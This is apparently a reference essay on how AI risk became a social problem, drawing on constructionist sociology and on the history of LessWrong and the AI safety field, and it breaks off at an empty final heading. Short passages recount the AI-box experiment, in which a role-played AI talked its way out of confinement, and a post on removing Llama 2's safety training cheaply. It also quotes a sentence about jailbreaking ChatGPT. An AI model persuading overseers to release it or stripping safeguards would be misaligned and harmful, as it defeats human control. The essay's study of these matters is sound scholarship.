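# How AI risk became a social problem: media campaigns and expert concern

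## How sociologists study the making of a social problem

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Small groups began to argue about it on web forums in the 2000s. Newspapers picked it up in the mid-2010s, and governments have held summits on it since 2023. Most writing on the subject is about whether the danger is real, whereas sociologists who study social problems ask who declares a condition dangerous, to whom, in what words, and with what success.

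There are two rival accounts of how AI risk became a social problem. The first is that media warnings to the broad public made it one. The second is that researchers, engineers and their supporters developed the concern among themselves, and that most of it remains within those groups. Either account could be true whether or not the danger is real. Nearly all the tools for deciding between them come from a branch of sociology that dates from the 1970s and had nothing to do with computers.

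### Problems as claims

In the opening chapter of Best and Harris's *Making Sense of Social Problems* (2013), Scott Harris explains why it is hard to define a social problem as a condition that harms a lot of people, which he calls the objectivist definition. It is unclear how many people count as a lot, whether a thousand or one per cent of a country, and who should measure the harm when people disagree over whether there is any, as with same-sex marriage. The definition is even harder to apply to extinction from AI, which has killed nobody so far and is a social problem, as large as one can get, only if predicted victims count.

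*Constructing Social Problems* (1977), by Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse, is the founding book of what sociologists now call constructionism. They had published its core definition in the journal *Social Problems* in 1973, describing a social problem as the process by which members of a group or society assert grievances and make claims, and in doing so define some putative condition as a problem. Sociologists who use this definition therefore study an activity, claims-making, which includes circulating petitions, testifying, organising boycotts and writing to newspapers. Anyone who does these things to press a claim is a claims-maker.

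The key word in that definition is "putative", which means "supposed" or "alleged". Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, quotes the sociologist Prudence Rains, who in a 1975 paper on deviance described the word as deliberately careful talk that lets a writer discuss a thing without committing to its existence. What the sociologist tries to find out also changes. Spector and Kitsuse studied the viability of a claim rather than its validity, asking how long it lasts and who takes it up, alters it or drops it.

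In the 1970s, members of the American Psychiatric Association took up charges that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and locking them in hospitals. According to Miller's *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* (2018), Spector and Kitsuse used this case to show that an analyst can study how the groups became involved, what causes they alleged and what evidence they offered without judging whether the charges were adequate.

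They also sketched a natural history in four stages. Claims-makers first persuade others that their concern is justified, then win acceptance for a response to it. Later, people attack the established response as inadequate, and finally some of them give up on it and set up alternative institutions. AI risk fits this order badly, because the people who worried about it early founded institutes and forums before any official body had a response to criticize.

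### "Constructed" does not mean "false"

When constructionist sociologists call a problem "socially constructed", they mean that people made it a public issue, not that somebody made it up, as the phrase usually implies outside sociology. Spector and Kitsuse opened their book by separating the sociology of organised crime from the sociology of "the social problem of organised crime". A person can study the second without doubting that gangsters exist. Best and Harris call every assertion about a problem a "claim", whether it comes from a government scientist or a crank, and the label implies neither belief nor disbelief. Temperatures may rise whether or not anyone notices, but whether a society argues about the rise and acts on it depends on people.

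The most serious objection to constructionism is that its practitioners did not keep the condition separate from the claims made about it. In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch examined a number of constructionist studies and repeatedly found the same move. The analyst declares neutrality about the condition, then explains a change in the claims by saying that the condition stayed the same. Spector and Kitsuse had done this themselves when they observed that official descriptions of marijuana changed while the drug did not, which is itself a claim about the drug. Woolgar and Pawluch called the move "ontological gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party, because the analyst draws the line between what is open to doubt and what is fact wherever the argument needs it.

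Constructionists split over how to reply. The strict camp, whose main statement is a 1993 essay by Peter Ibarra and Kitsuse, tightened the rule so that analysts may mention the condition only where a claims-maker does. The contextual camp followed Joel Best, a sociologist at the University of Delaware, who answered that nobody could do research to that standard. Contextual constructionists focus on the claims but allow themselves careful references to the world in which people make them. Schneider regards this as the compromise that Spector and Kitsuse had set out to refuse. He also points out that Woolgar and Pawluch thought the inconsistency ran through every attempt to explain social life, not just constructionism. Spector, looking back after forty years, called Woolgar and Pawluch's point essentially philosophical. He seemed content for younger researchers to choose either camp, as long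 as they did not try to explain what causes the conditions.

For AI the contextual reply is the more usable one, but a writer who adopts it can still gerrymander in either direction. Saying that only the headlines changed in the spring of 2023, and not the technology, is a judgement about the technology, and so is saying that worry grew because the systems became more dangerous. A contextual analyst can use release dates, test results and company announcements as things that speakers knew about and pointed to, but has to leave claims about whether they add up to a danger to the speakers.

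### Taking a claim apart

Best also supplied the standard tool for reading a claim closely, which is to divide it into three parts. *Defining Social Problems*, a chapter by Buday and OpenAI's ChatGPT in an online course book, explains these parts with references to Best's textbook. The grounds are assertions about the problem: that it exists, what kind of problem it is, whom it hurts, who is to blame and how widespread it is, often with an alarming number. The warrants are the reasons to care, and usually appeal to a moral principle. The conclusions are what the claims-maker wants done.

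"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies," the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is an example of an AI warning. Karanam, of University College London, quotes it as one of many such warnings that have filled the headlines.

Most of the sentence is grounds. It names a harm (death), a cause (building the thing) and a scale, which it gives as "everyone", the largest possible figure, where a campaigner against drunk driving would offer a statistic. It names no particular villain, only "anyone". It also lacks a typical case. The drunk-driving campaigner can show a photograph of a wrecked car, but nobody can photograph an extinction that has not happened, so campaigners on AI risk have to use argument in place of examples.

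The warrant is left unstated, since few readers need a reason to prefer survival. It is unusual because it appeals to self-interest. Warrants generally appeal to sympathy for a blameless victim, but here the victims are the audience and the people building AI.

The conclusion is missing too, but it nearly follows from the wording. If a single builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone, one cautious company that abstains saves nobody, and only a rule that binds all builders would help. Many people in the AI industry accept similar grounds but draw the opposite conclusion, that careful people should build the technology first because it may be lethal. Best's scheme makes it easy to tell the two camps apart, though in a newspaper they can look like allies sounding the same alarm.

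Arguments on the other side can be divided into grounds, warrant and conclusion just as well. In the think tank paper *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) argue that exaggerated and misleading worries have crowded out reasonable discussion (grounds), that generative AI has valuable uses in health care, education and elsewhere (warrant), and that policymakers should hold off on new rules aimed at it until the hysteria passes (conclusion). Ibarra and Kitsuse called this type of reply the counter-rhetoric of hysteria, in which the speaker responds to a claim by describing the emotional state of the people who make it.

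The term "tech panic" comes from "moral panic", which the sociologist Stanley Cohen made famous in 1972 with a study of British reactions to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and Rockers, at seaside towns. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, the police and magistrates responded to the coverage, and the young people became what Cohen called folk devils. A moral panic is roughly a public alarm out of proportion to its object. The idea is useful when someone can measure the damage, but it is awkward for a constructionist because calling alarm "out of proportion" means judging the condition itself. That judgment is even harder with AI risk, because the event that would settle whether the alarm is proportionate has not happened and may never happen. A constructionist can study the people who call worry about AI a panic, but agreeing with them would mean taking a side.

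### Who gets a hearing

A claim's chances of success can depend heavily on who makes it. Best distinguishes insider from outsider claims-makers. Insiders, such as lobbyists, professional associations, senior officials and large companies, have ready access to decision-makers. They can press a claim in a meeting and may prefer to keep it out of the press. Outsiders lack that access, so they hold marches, write open letters and court journalists to get the press and the public to apply pressure for them. Claims-makers can change position. A company researcher who resigns to speak publicly, for example, gives up access to decision-makers and gains access to the press and the public.

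The distinction affects the evidence available, because insider claims leave fewer traces. In *COVID-19 and U.S. Disputes Over Authority, 2020–2021*, Best and Monahan (2022) acknowledge that constructionists have mostly studied secondary claims, the versions journalists have already tidied up, and have neglected the messier primary claims that journalists work from. They also acknowledge that researchers tend to start from a known outcome, such as a new law, and trace it backwards, so they miss failed campaigns and false starts.

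Even claims-makers whom reporters like face a shortage of space. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk's model in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures, courts and other public arenas each have a "carrying capacity", a limit to the number of problems they can take on at once, so the people who promote problems compete for places. Drama helps them win a place, and they have to keep supplying it because audiences tire. The arenas are also connected. A hearing produces news stories, the stories prompt another hearing, and a problem that has entered one arena can grow through this feedback. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy: a few problems become celebrities, more get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay at the margins of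 public discussion.

Under this model, the attention a problem gets is poor evidence of how serious it is, or even of how many people worry about it. For example, a problem can lose front-page coverage because a war has started.

Hilgartner and Bosk wrote when a handful of television networks and news magazines dominated American news. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008) extended their model to blogs, which add carrying capacity and give outsiders more openings. In Best and Monahan's less optimistic account, the internet has created far more arenas, with smaller and more like-minded audiences, so it is easier to make a claim but harder to get it in front of a broad public. Concern about AI risk developed under these conditions. Anyone with a browser can read a specialist web forum, but the people who write there are mostly writing for each other, so the fact that a post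 was public is little evidence of whom its author meant to reach.

### Global warming before and after 1988

Global warming illustrates the whole process and shows that a problem can be both socially constructed and real. Charles David Keeling began regular measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. In 1965 a panel of scientific advisers described the likely effects of rising carbon dioxide to President Lyndon Johnson, and in 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much warming a doubling of the gas would cause. Most of the public paid no attention during this period.

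In the summer of 1988, the United States had extraordinary heat and drought. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and the subject became front-page news. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 1992 that the weather was what drew the public's attention. Scientists had been making the claim for years without much public response, but it took off when it could "piggyback" on a dramatic event that people were living through, which produced what Ungar called a social scare. He also found that the scare faded. By the time he wrote, global warming had already lost some of its standing as a celebrity problem, although no one thought it had been solved.

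This case shows the difference between expert concern, insider claims and public claims-making. Specialists who argued in journals over how clouds would respond to warming shared a concern among themselves. Advisers who wrote to a president made an insider claim, addressed to someone with power but not to the public. Hansen's testimony and its coverage were claims-making in a public arena. Experts had been worried for decades before the publicity of 1988. The publicity also changed the issue from a technical question about the atmosphere into a political dispute about energy.

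AI risk had a similar jolt when chatbots reached a mass public. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of risk discussions on the web forum LessWrong, describes the recent advances as having introduced advanced AI to the public and broadened the debate over its dangers. The parallel is limited, because a drought is a small sample of the harm that climate scientists had predicted, while a fluent chatbot shows at most that the machines can do more than people had thought. Treating that as grounds for alarm about human extinction takes several further steps of argument, and supporters and critics of the warnings disagree about nearly all of them.

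### Three meanings of "vernacular"

"Vernacular concern" would be a good name for the specialists' talk before 1988, except that sociologists already use "vernacular" in two other senses.

Ibarra and Kitsuse use "vernacular" to mean the everyday moral language in which people make claims, so every claim is vernacular, including a company's press release. In a 1993 essay, they catalogued the stock idioms of this language, among them the rhetoric of loss (something precious is disappearing), of entitlement (someone lacks what others have) and of endangerment (something threatens health or safety).

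Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, is associated with a different sense of the term, which refers to the practical knowledge of lay people and workers rather than the formal knowledge of official experts. His best-known case concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached their hills. Government scientists wrongly expected the contamination to pass within weeks, partly because they had relied on how caesium behaves in other types of soil. Their advice on managing the flocks also ignored what the farmers knew about how hill sheep graze.

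Applied to AI risk, "vernacular concern" means a worry that a group holds and works out in its own vocabulary without campaigning to persuade outsiders. People who discuss AI risk among themselves usually use terms such as "takeoff" (how fast AI would improve once it could improve itself) and "p(doom)" (a speaker's personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe), rather than the everyday moral language that interested Ibarra and Kitsuse. Many of them build AI systems, so they are not lay people in Wynne's sense.

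Best and Harris say that a social problem requires at least one person to notice a situation, find it troubling and tell others, so a worry that never leaves a small group can count. They add that an issue becomes a "real" problem only when enough people, or sufficiently powerful ones, accept it as legitimate. Miller thinks sociologists have paid too much attention to this wider acceptance. He argues that claims-making need not involve a campaign to stir up the public or change an institution, and he wants research on how co-workers, neighbours and families use the categories of social problems in ordinary talk. Few constructionists have taken up his suggestion, which may partly explain why the forums where people first argued about AI risk have had so little academic study.

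### Constructionists on AI

Best and Brian Monahan, of Baldwin Wallace University, now write the leading constructionist textbook together. The fifth edition, Best and Monahan's *Social Problems* (2025), teaches the construction process stage by stage. On 21 November 2025 they applied the framework to AI in a workshop that their publisher announced as W. W. Norton's *Problem or Panacea* (2025). The subtitle included the phrase "the Legacy of Technology Panics", and the workshop was meant to help people assess a strange mixture of utopian and cataclysmic forecasts. This approach treats both the promise of a cure for cancer and the prediction of extinction as claims that a sociologist should examine. The workshop was a teaching event, and the two do not appear to have published a full case study of AI.

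Best and Monahan's work on the pandemic suggests how a study of AI risk might go. In remarks printed by his publisher, W. W. Norton, Best warned against treating COVID-19 as a single social problem, because people were making many different claims about it. He and Monahan later sorted the disputants into four groups, by whether they were experts and whether they held government office, and found disputes between the groups and within each of them. AI looks similar. Job losses, biased software, faked videos and human extinction are separate problems with separate claims-makers, who often resent the attention the others get. Sorting them by expertise and office would give a different result, though, because the state employs many of the relevant experts in an epidemic, while a large share of AI experts work for the companies whose products are in dispute and so often have a commercial interest.

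Vassilis Galanos approached the subject through the sociology of technology in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk at the University of Edinburgh. He treated "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk" as terms that mean different things to different social groups, with various actors competing to make their own version the credible one.

### Two accounts and four questions

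The publicity account has at least two versions. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that frightening stories draw larger audiences than cheerful ones, and that companies and commentators have discovered they can exploit this. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes something closer to lobbying, and compares the heads of AI companies with those of tobacco companies. It concedes that a secret pact is less likely than executives each noticing the story's power and promoting it. Both are commentary by organisations with a position on regulation, and the second qualifies many of its claims about motive with "perhaps" or "probably". Critics who make this argument also risk criti-hype, in which people attacking a technology may accept and spread inflated claims about its power.

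The vernacular account starts from an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge and bring both into policy. On this account, its members had the worry, the arguments and the jargon long before journalists covered the subject, and they would carry on if the coverage stopped.

Each account predicts something different, and four questions bring out the difference.

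| Question | If publicity built the problem | If the concern is vernacular |
|---|---|---|
| Did worry or coverage come first? | Coverage; worry rises after it and sinks when it stops | Worry, perhaps by years; it survives a lull in coverage |
| Whom did the speaker address? | Readers, viewers, voters | Colleagues, funders, fellow forum members |
| Whose vocabulary did the speaker use? | Images that anyone knows, such as nuclear war or killer robots | Terms that an outsider would need explained |
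| What did the speaker gain or lose? | An audience, money, influence over new rules | Standing within the group; outside it little, or a loss |

The questions were written for this reference. They draw on the work described above, but sociologists have not tested them. The nearest precedent is *Beyond Case Studies* (Best, 2015), which proposed that researchers connect cases by problem, frame, claims-makers, place or time instead of studying each one alone. The AI cases involve roughly the same problem but different claims-makers and dates.

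Insider claims-making fits neither column well. A researcher's private briefing to a minister counts against the publicity account because it doesn't involve the public, but it also takes the worry outside the group. Many real cases will also fit partly in both columns. For example, a company can publish a document full of engineers' jargon and make sure that reporters receive it the same morning.

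The evidence is also biased toward publicity as the explanation. Newspapers date their stories, while conversations in laboratories leave no record, so coverage is easier to date than worry. Web forums help because their posts have timestamps. Famous warnings are famous because the media carried them, so any list of well-known episodes will favor the publicity account from the start.

The question of what a speaker gains or loses by giving a warning is the easiest to misuse. A speaker who profits from a warning may still believe it, since people are often paid to say what they think. A loss is better evidence of belief, because few people give up money or a career to say something they consider false. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the speaker lost overall, because someone who gives up a salary may gain a reputation.

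## LessWrong and the network of funders, courses and careers around it

The fear that machines could escape human control is older than the people who now organise around it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more capable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the idea from Wiener through cybernetics to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The vernacular account requires a group rather than one famous man, and that group formed about forty years after Wiener's warning, on mailing lists that hardly any journalists read.

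### From mailing lists to a forum

In the 1990s a mailing list called Extropians brought together people who looked forward to life extension, space travel and thinking machines. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who taught himself about AI and never went to university. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the creation of machines smarter than people. He soon decided that such a machine would be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it decent goals, a problem he called "Friendly AI".

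In 2001 Yudkowsky opened his own mailing list, SL4, named after "shock level four", his label for people whom no future technology could startle, a group that excluded most of the public. In 2002 its members argued over whether a superhuman AI would be safe if its makers locked it in a box and let it communicate only by text. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against a member who was sure he would never open the box. The member let him out, but the two had agreed in advance not to publish the conversation, so the public could not see what had persuaded him.

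The paperclip maximiser comes from the same circle. It is an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them, including people. It illustrates how a machine could kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky used the image on the Extropians list in 2003. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it with a paper the same year, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

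LessWrong opened in 2009 to host Yudkowsky's essays, most of which were about probability and self-deception. He had found that he could not get people to follow his argument about AI until they agreed with him about how to reason. Yudkowsky's institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and began campaigning publicly years later. In 2018 LessWrong's staff added the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for specialists.

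The software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on human extinction by AI since at least 2008. The worry therefore came years before the media coverage.

### Whom the posts addressed

From late 2009, a LessWrong member using the name Clippy posted in character as a paperclip maximiser, and other members argued with it politely. In 2011 another member, Alexander Kruel, emailed AI researchers a questionnaire and posted their answers. He asked them, among other things, how probable human extinction would be if AI were badly built. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, answered that it might be 5 per cent or 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. The blogger Goedecke dates the abbreviation "p(doom)" to about the same time, but from memory, so the year is uncertain.

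On 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. By then "alignment" had replaced "Friendly AI" as the term for giving machines the right goals. He suggested that readers work to raise the log odds of survival anyway, and count each improvement as dignity. To follow the post, readers had to know what log odds are, what MIRI had been trying to do, and how far an April Fools' post was a joke.

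The community kept writing in a style unsuited to publicity, even when newspapers were full of AI. In a post from April 2023, MIRI's Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine drawing "a random plan from the space of all writable plans", weighted by length. He concluded that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone if it achieved something superhumanly ambitious.

The forum's design also favours established members. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and votes from people with high scores count for more. In the site's 2023 survey, which only 558 people answered, the median age was 29, about 89 per cent of respondents were male at birth, and over half worked in computing.

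The group also tried to persuade outsiders. The Singularity Institute asked for donations and held public conferences from 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons like a LessWrong member, and Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers said it helped draw them into the field. Yudkowsky was looking for a few hundred people who would change their careers, not the millions of mildly worried people that a publicity campaign needs. "Recruitment" therefore describes this work better than "publicity" or "vernacular concern", and most of the network that grew up later exists to recruit people.

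### A forum changes its subject

The study of LessWrong that described ChatGPT as having introduced advanced AI to the public also measured the forum's response. The researchers collected posts under the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. After cleaning the data, they had 884 posts.

They read 20 popular posts and comments, then six posts closely, and identified two framings. Abstract risk is the philosophical kind, in which a future machine destroys humanity through its own agency, and their example was Bensinger's post. Tangible risk is about what people could do with existing systems, and posts with this framing use experiments as evidence. The example was a 2023 post reporting that one graphics processor and less than $200 were enough to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that Meta had released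 for anyone to download.

To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each framing and used a program that turns text into vectors to measure how similar each post was to them. A post's score for a framing was 0.7 times its similarity to the closest model sentence plus 0.3 times its average similarity to all 32. The researchers assigned each post to the framing with the higher score. Three people then classified a sample of 40 posts by hand and settled their disagreements. The program matched their agreed classification on 85 per cent of the sample, slightly above the 80 per cent agreement between pairs of human coders. Because the sample had only 40 posts, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 93 per cent.

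Tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent of the total after ChatGPT. The researchers thought this count overstated the change, because many posts mix the two framings, so they also gave each post a "lean" between −1 (abstract) and +1 (tangible). Among the 55 per cent of posts left after they dropped those the program was unsure about, the average lean rose by 0.0443, or 0.41 standard deviations. They call that medium to large, but it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) on the usual benchmarks. The average also rose when they weighted posts by the program's confidence and when they used the lean of every post. The shift after GPT-4 in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts.

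A flaw in the design could account for part of this. One of the example sentences for tangible risk was "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols." Nobody could write about ChatGPT before it existed, so later posts would resemble that sentence more even if members' worries had not changed. Running the program again without product names would show how much they affected the result.

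The researchers also asked whether the forum had split into camps, and concluded that it had not, because 94 per cent of authors had written in both framings. That figure fell to 2.3 per cent when they counted only the most clear-cut posts. The original collection held 901 posts by 454 authors, so 94 per cent could have written separate posts in each framing only if nearly everyone wrote about two posts, one of each. More likely, a single mixed post counted towards both framings. That would still be evidence against camps, since it would mean that individual posts mix the framings, which the human coders also complained about.

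After ChatGPT's release, discussion on the forum moved away from extinction and towards malware and disabled safeguards. This is hard to explain by members following the news, because the headlines that made AI risk famous in 2023 were about extinction. A simpler explanation is that members now had a capable system to experiment on. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT's release was both a technical event and a press event, and because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been paying for much AI safety work, went bankrupt the same month. GPT-3 would make a better test, because OpenAI opened it to selected developers in 2020 with much less public notice. If the forum's subject shifted then too, the press had little to do with it, but the study's data do not go back that far.

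Whatever the cause, members moved only partly away from abstract discussion, and about 60 per cent of the posts were still abstract a year into the chatbot era.

### An epistemic community

By this time the forum was part of a larger community, which Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, studied with colleagues there, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They published *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography based on observing the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (the movement to do the most good per dollar or hour), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to future generations) and existential risk have merged into a single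 epistemic community.

Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four sites where this happens. The first, web forums and career advice, brings people in. Forecasting turns the worry into dates and percentages that others can quote. Research papers, often posted on the forums, turn the worry into technical problems. Prize competitions pay outsiders and newcomers to work on questions the community has chosen.

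In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, the exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, published its own estimates of AI risk. It put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI at 15 per cent if such AI arrived by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change its estimates substantially. The offer suggests that the fund wanted to do more than frighten people. But the fund chose the question, the format and the judges, and the contest had no place for entrants who thought such probabilities were meaningless.

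Ahmed and her colleagues make a good case that the community exists, but a weaker one that it is unusual. Every academic discipline has career advisers, prizes and papers that its members write for each other. To show that AI safety is more closed than, say, particle physics, they would have needed a comparison, and they deliberately left neighbouring groups out. Their study also appeared in an issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors were not neutral. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports their argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish.

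Their point about where members work matters more to the two accounts. Members have jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a worry that began on a forum can become a claim made by insiders without any newspaper coverage.

### How a student enters the field

The community refers to recruiting and training people as "field-building". *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the effective altruists' site, the EA Forum, defines it as a family of interventions for growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community. The rationale is that a researcher who persuades two equally able people to join has contributed more than one career's worth of work. Members have also pointed out that no research would get done if everyone recruited instead.

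A typical route into AI safety work starts at university, where a computer science student joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then looks for career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that ranks power-seeking AI as the top area to work on, above engineered pandemics and climate change, and runs a job board. Next comes an introductory course, for instance with the training organisation BlueDot. According to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, 37 per cent of one 2022 BlueDot cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Many of them had probably meant to do so before they enrolled, so the figure is weak evidence of the course's effect.

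Research training comes next. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs beginners with established researchers. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. One example of the work its scholars produce is the Llama post, which Simon Lermen wrote in 2023 with his mentor, Jeffrey Ladish, and posted on LessWrong, where future employers would see it. The EA Crux Project estimates that moving one person into the field costs $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme.

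Graduates can then stay in the network by applying for grants or taking jobs at AI companies or at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the abilities of new models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from the field's main funder.

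This network complicates the question of what speakers gain or lose by warning about AI. In 2003, people who worried about paperclip maximisers gained only a reputation for strangeness, so there is little reason to doubt that the early members meant what they wrote. By the 2020s, the same opinion could lead to a grant, a job and a circle of friends. People who express it may be just as sincere, but they no longer have to accept a personal disadvantage, which was the evidence of the early members' sincerity.

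### Staff and money

The AI safety field is small despite its influence. The EA Crux Project, citing *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives a total of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, of whom 600 do technical work. Since 2020 the technical side has grown by about 21 per cent a year and the rest by 30 per cent. The project also puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. These totals are second-hand and depend heavily on who is counted as working on safety.

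The firmest figure is for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. That is more than $100 million a year over slightly less than two years. The categories differ, so the two sums are not exactly comparable, but one organisation clearly supplies a very large part of the philanthropic money. Governments have also provided funding since 2023, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has brought in ministers and security officials who never belonged to the forums.

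### The charge of insularity

Transformer's article also makes the fullest case against the network. It argues that groupthink can pass for truth because funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in London and the Bay Area, and often share houses, friends and partners. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the fashion for it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Academics in language processing complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods because they do not read the literature. The article also quotes researchers who compare current work on "scheming" AI systems with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists saw language in chimpanzees because they badly wanted to find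 it.

The Alignment Forum's moderators expect applicants, even those who work on alignment professionally, to have written good posts on LessWrong first. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

The best reply is that academic publishing is slow. Even a fast conference takes three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. University computer scientists have largely abandoned journals too, and post their papers online before review. The field also worked almost alone for years because most academics thought it fringe, so it is a little unfair for them to complain that it keeps to itself. Defenders of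 the network, replying to the article on Transformer, add that most MATS scholars publish at the main conferences, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest.

As for groupthink, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, found them more divided than outsiders tend to assume. The interviewer also asked them what mistakes their community had made. But people who disagree about much else can still share the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Another question was which research would most reduce that risk, and somebody who thinks it is negligible would not have been among the 17. As a practical remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends publishing the materials behind a result so that strangers can check them instead of relying on reputation.

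Transformer's article accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", or advertising the danger of their products to pose as the responsible builders. Yet a former OpenAI researcher told the newsletter that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" inside the company than claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a large staff combing drafts for anything unflattering. Both the accusation and these accounts could be true if executives like to talk about danger in general but dislike employees who document specific dangers. But the accounts are hard to square with the publicity account, because a company that simply profited from fear would not need staff to check drafts for unflattering material.

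Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. It is among the most basic arguments on LessWrong, but 21 per cent had heard of it, while 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The concern is evidently more widespread than knowledge of the reasoning that produced it, so many experts must have acquired it without reading the forums closely, if at all.

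### Safety and ethics

A rival group of researchers, usually called AI ethics, studies harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions about loans or policing. Some of them argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. The complaint has some basis, because public arenas have limited room for problems. Engineers on the safety side answer that they can't tell from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model.

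The two sides also disagree about what "safety" means. On the simplest definition, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent harm from AI, which includes the work ethics researchers were already doing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this definition appealing but show that it conflicts with how the safety community talks, since its members tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

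Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the gap between the two fields through co-authorship rather than citations. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same field. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

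The gap between the camps is real but looks smaller on inspection. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors carry 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is still 53 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration reflects how scientific collaboration works. Of authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both sides. The published percentages fit together only if the calculation left these people out or assigned each of them to a camp, and in either case the headline number hides the largest group in the data. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and forum posts, where a good deal of safety work appears.

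*Whose Safety?* (2026), based on a similar body of papers, reports a finding that could count against the vernacular account. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were about interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Catastrophic risks, which "motivate the field's public case", were almost absent. A sceptic could conclude that the field talks to the public about extinction while its daily work is ordinary engineering. Safety researchers would answer that they study interpretability because they fear catastrophe, and that a conference reviewer does not need to hear about the fear. The posts on LessWrong support the researchers' answer, since the same people write there at length to each other about extinction. But anyone who reads only the peer-reviewed papers will miss the concern almost entirely.

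### Two anthropologists

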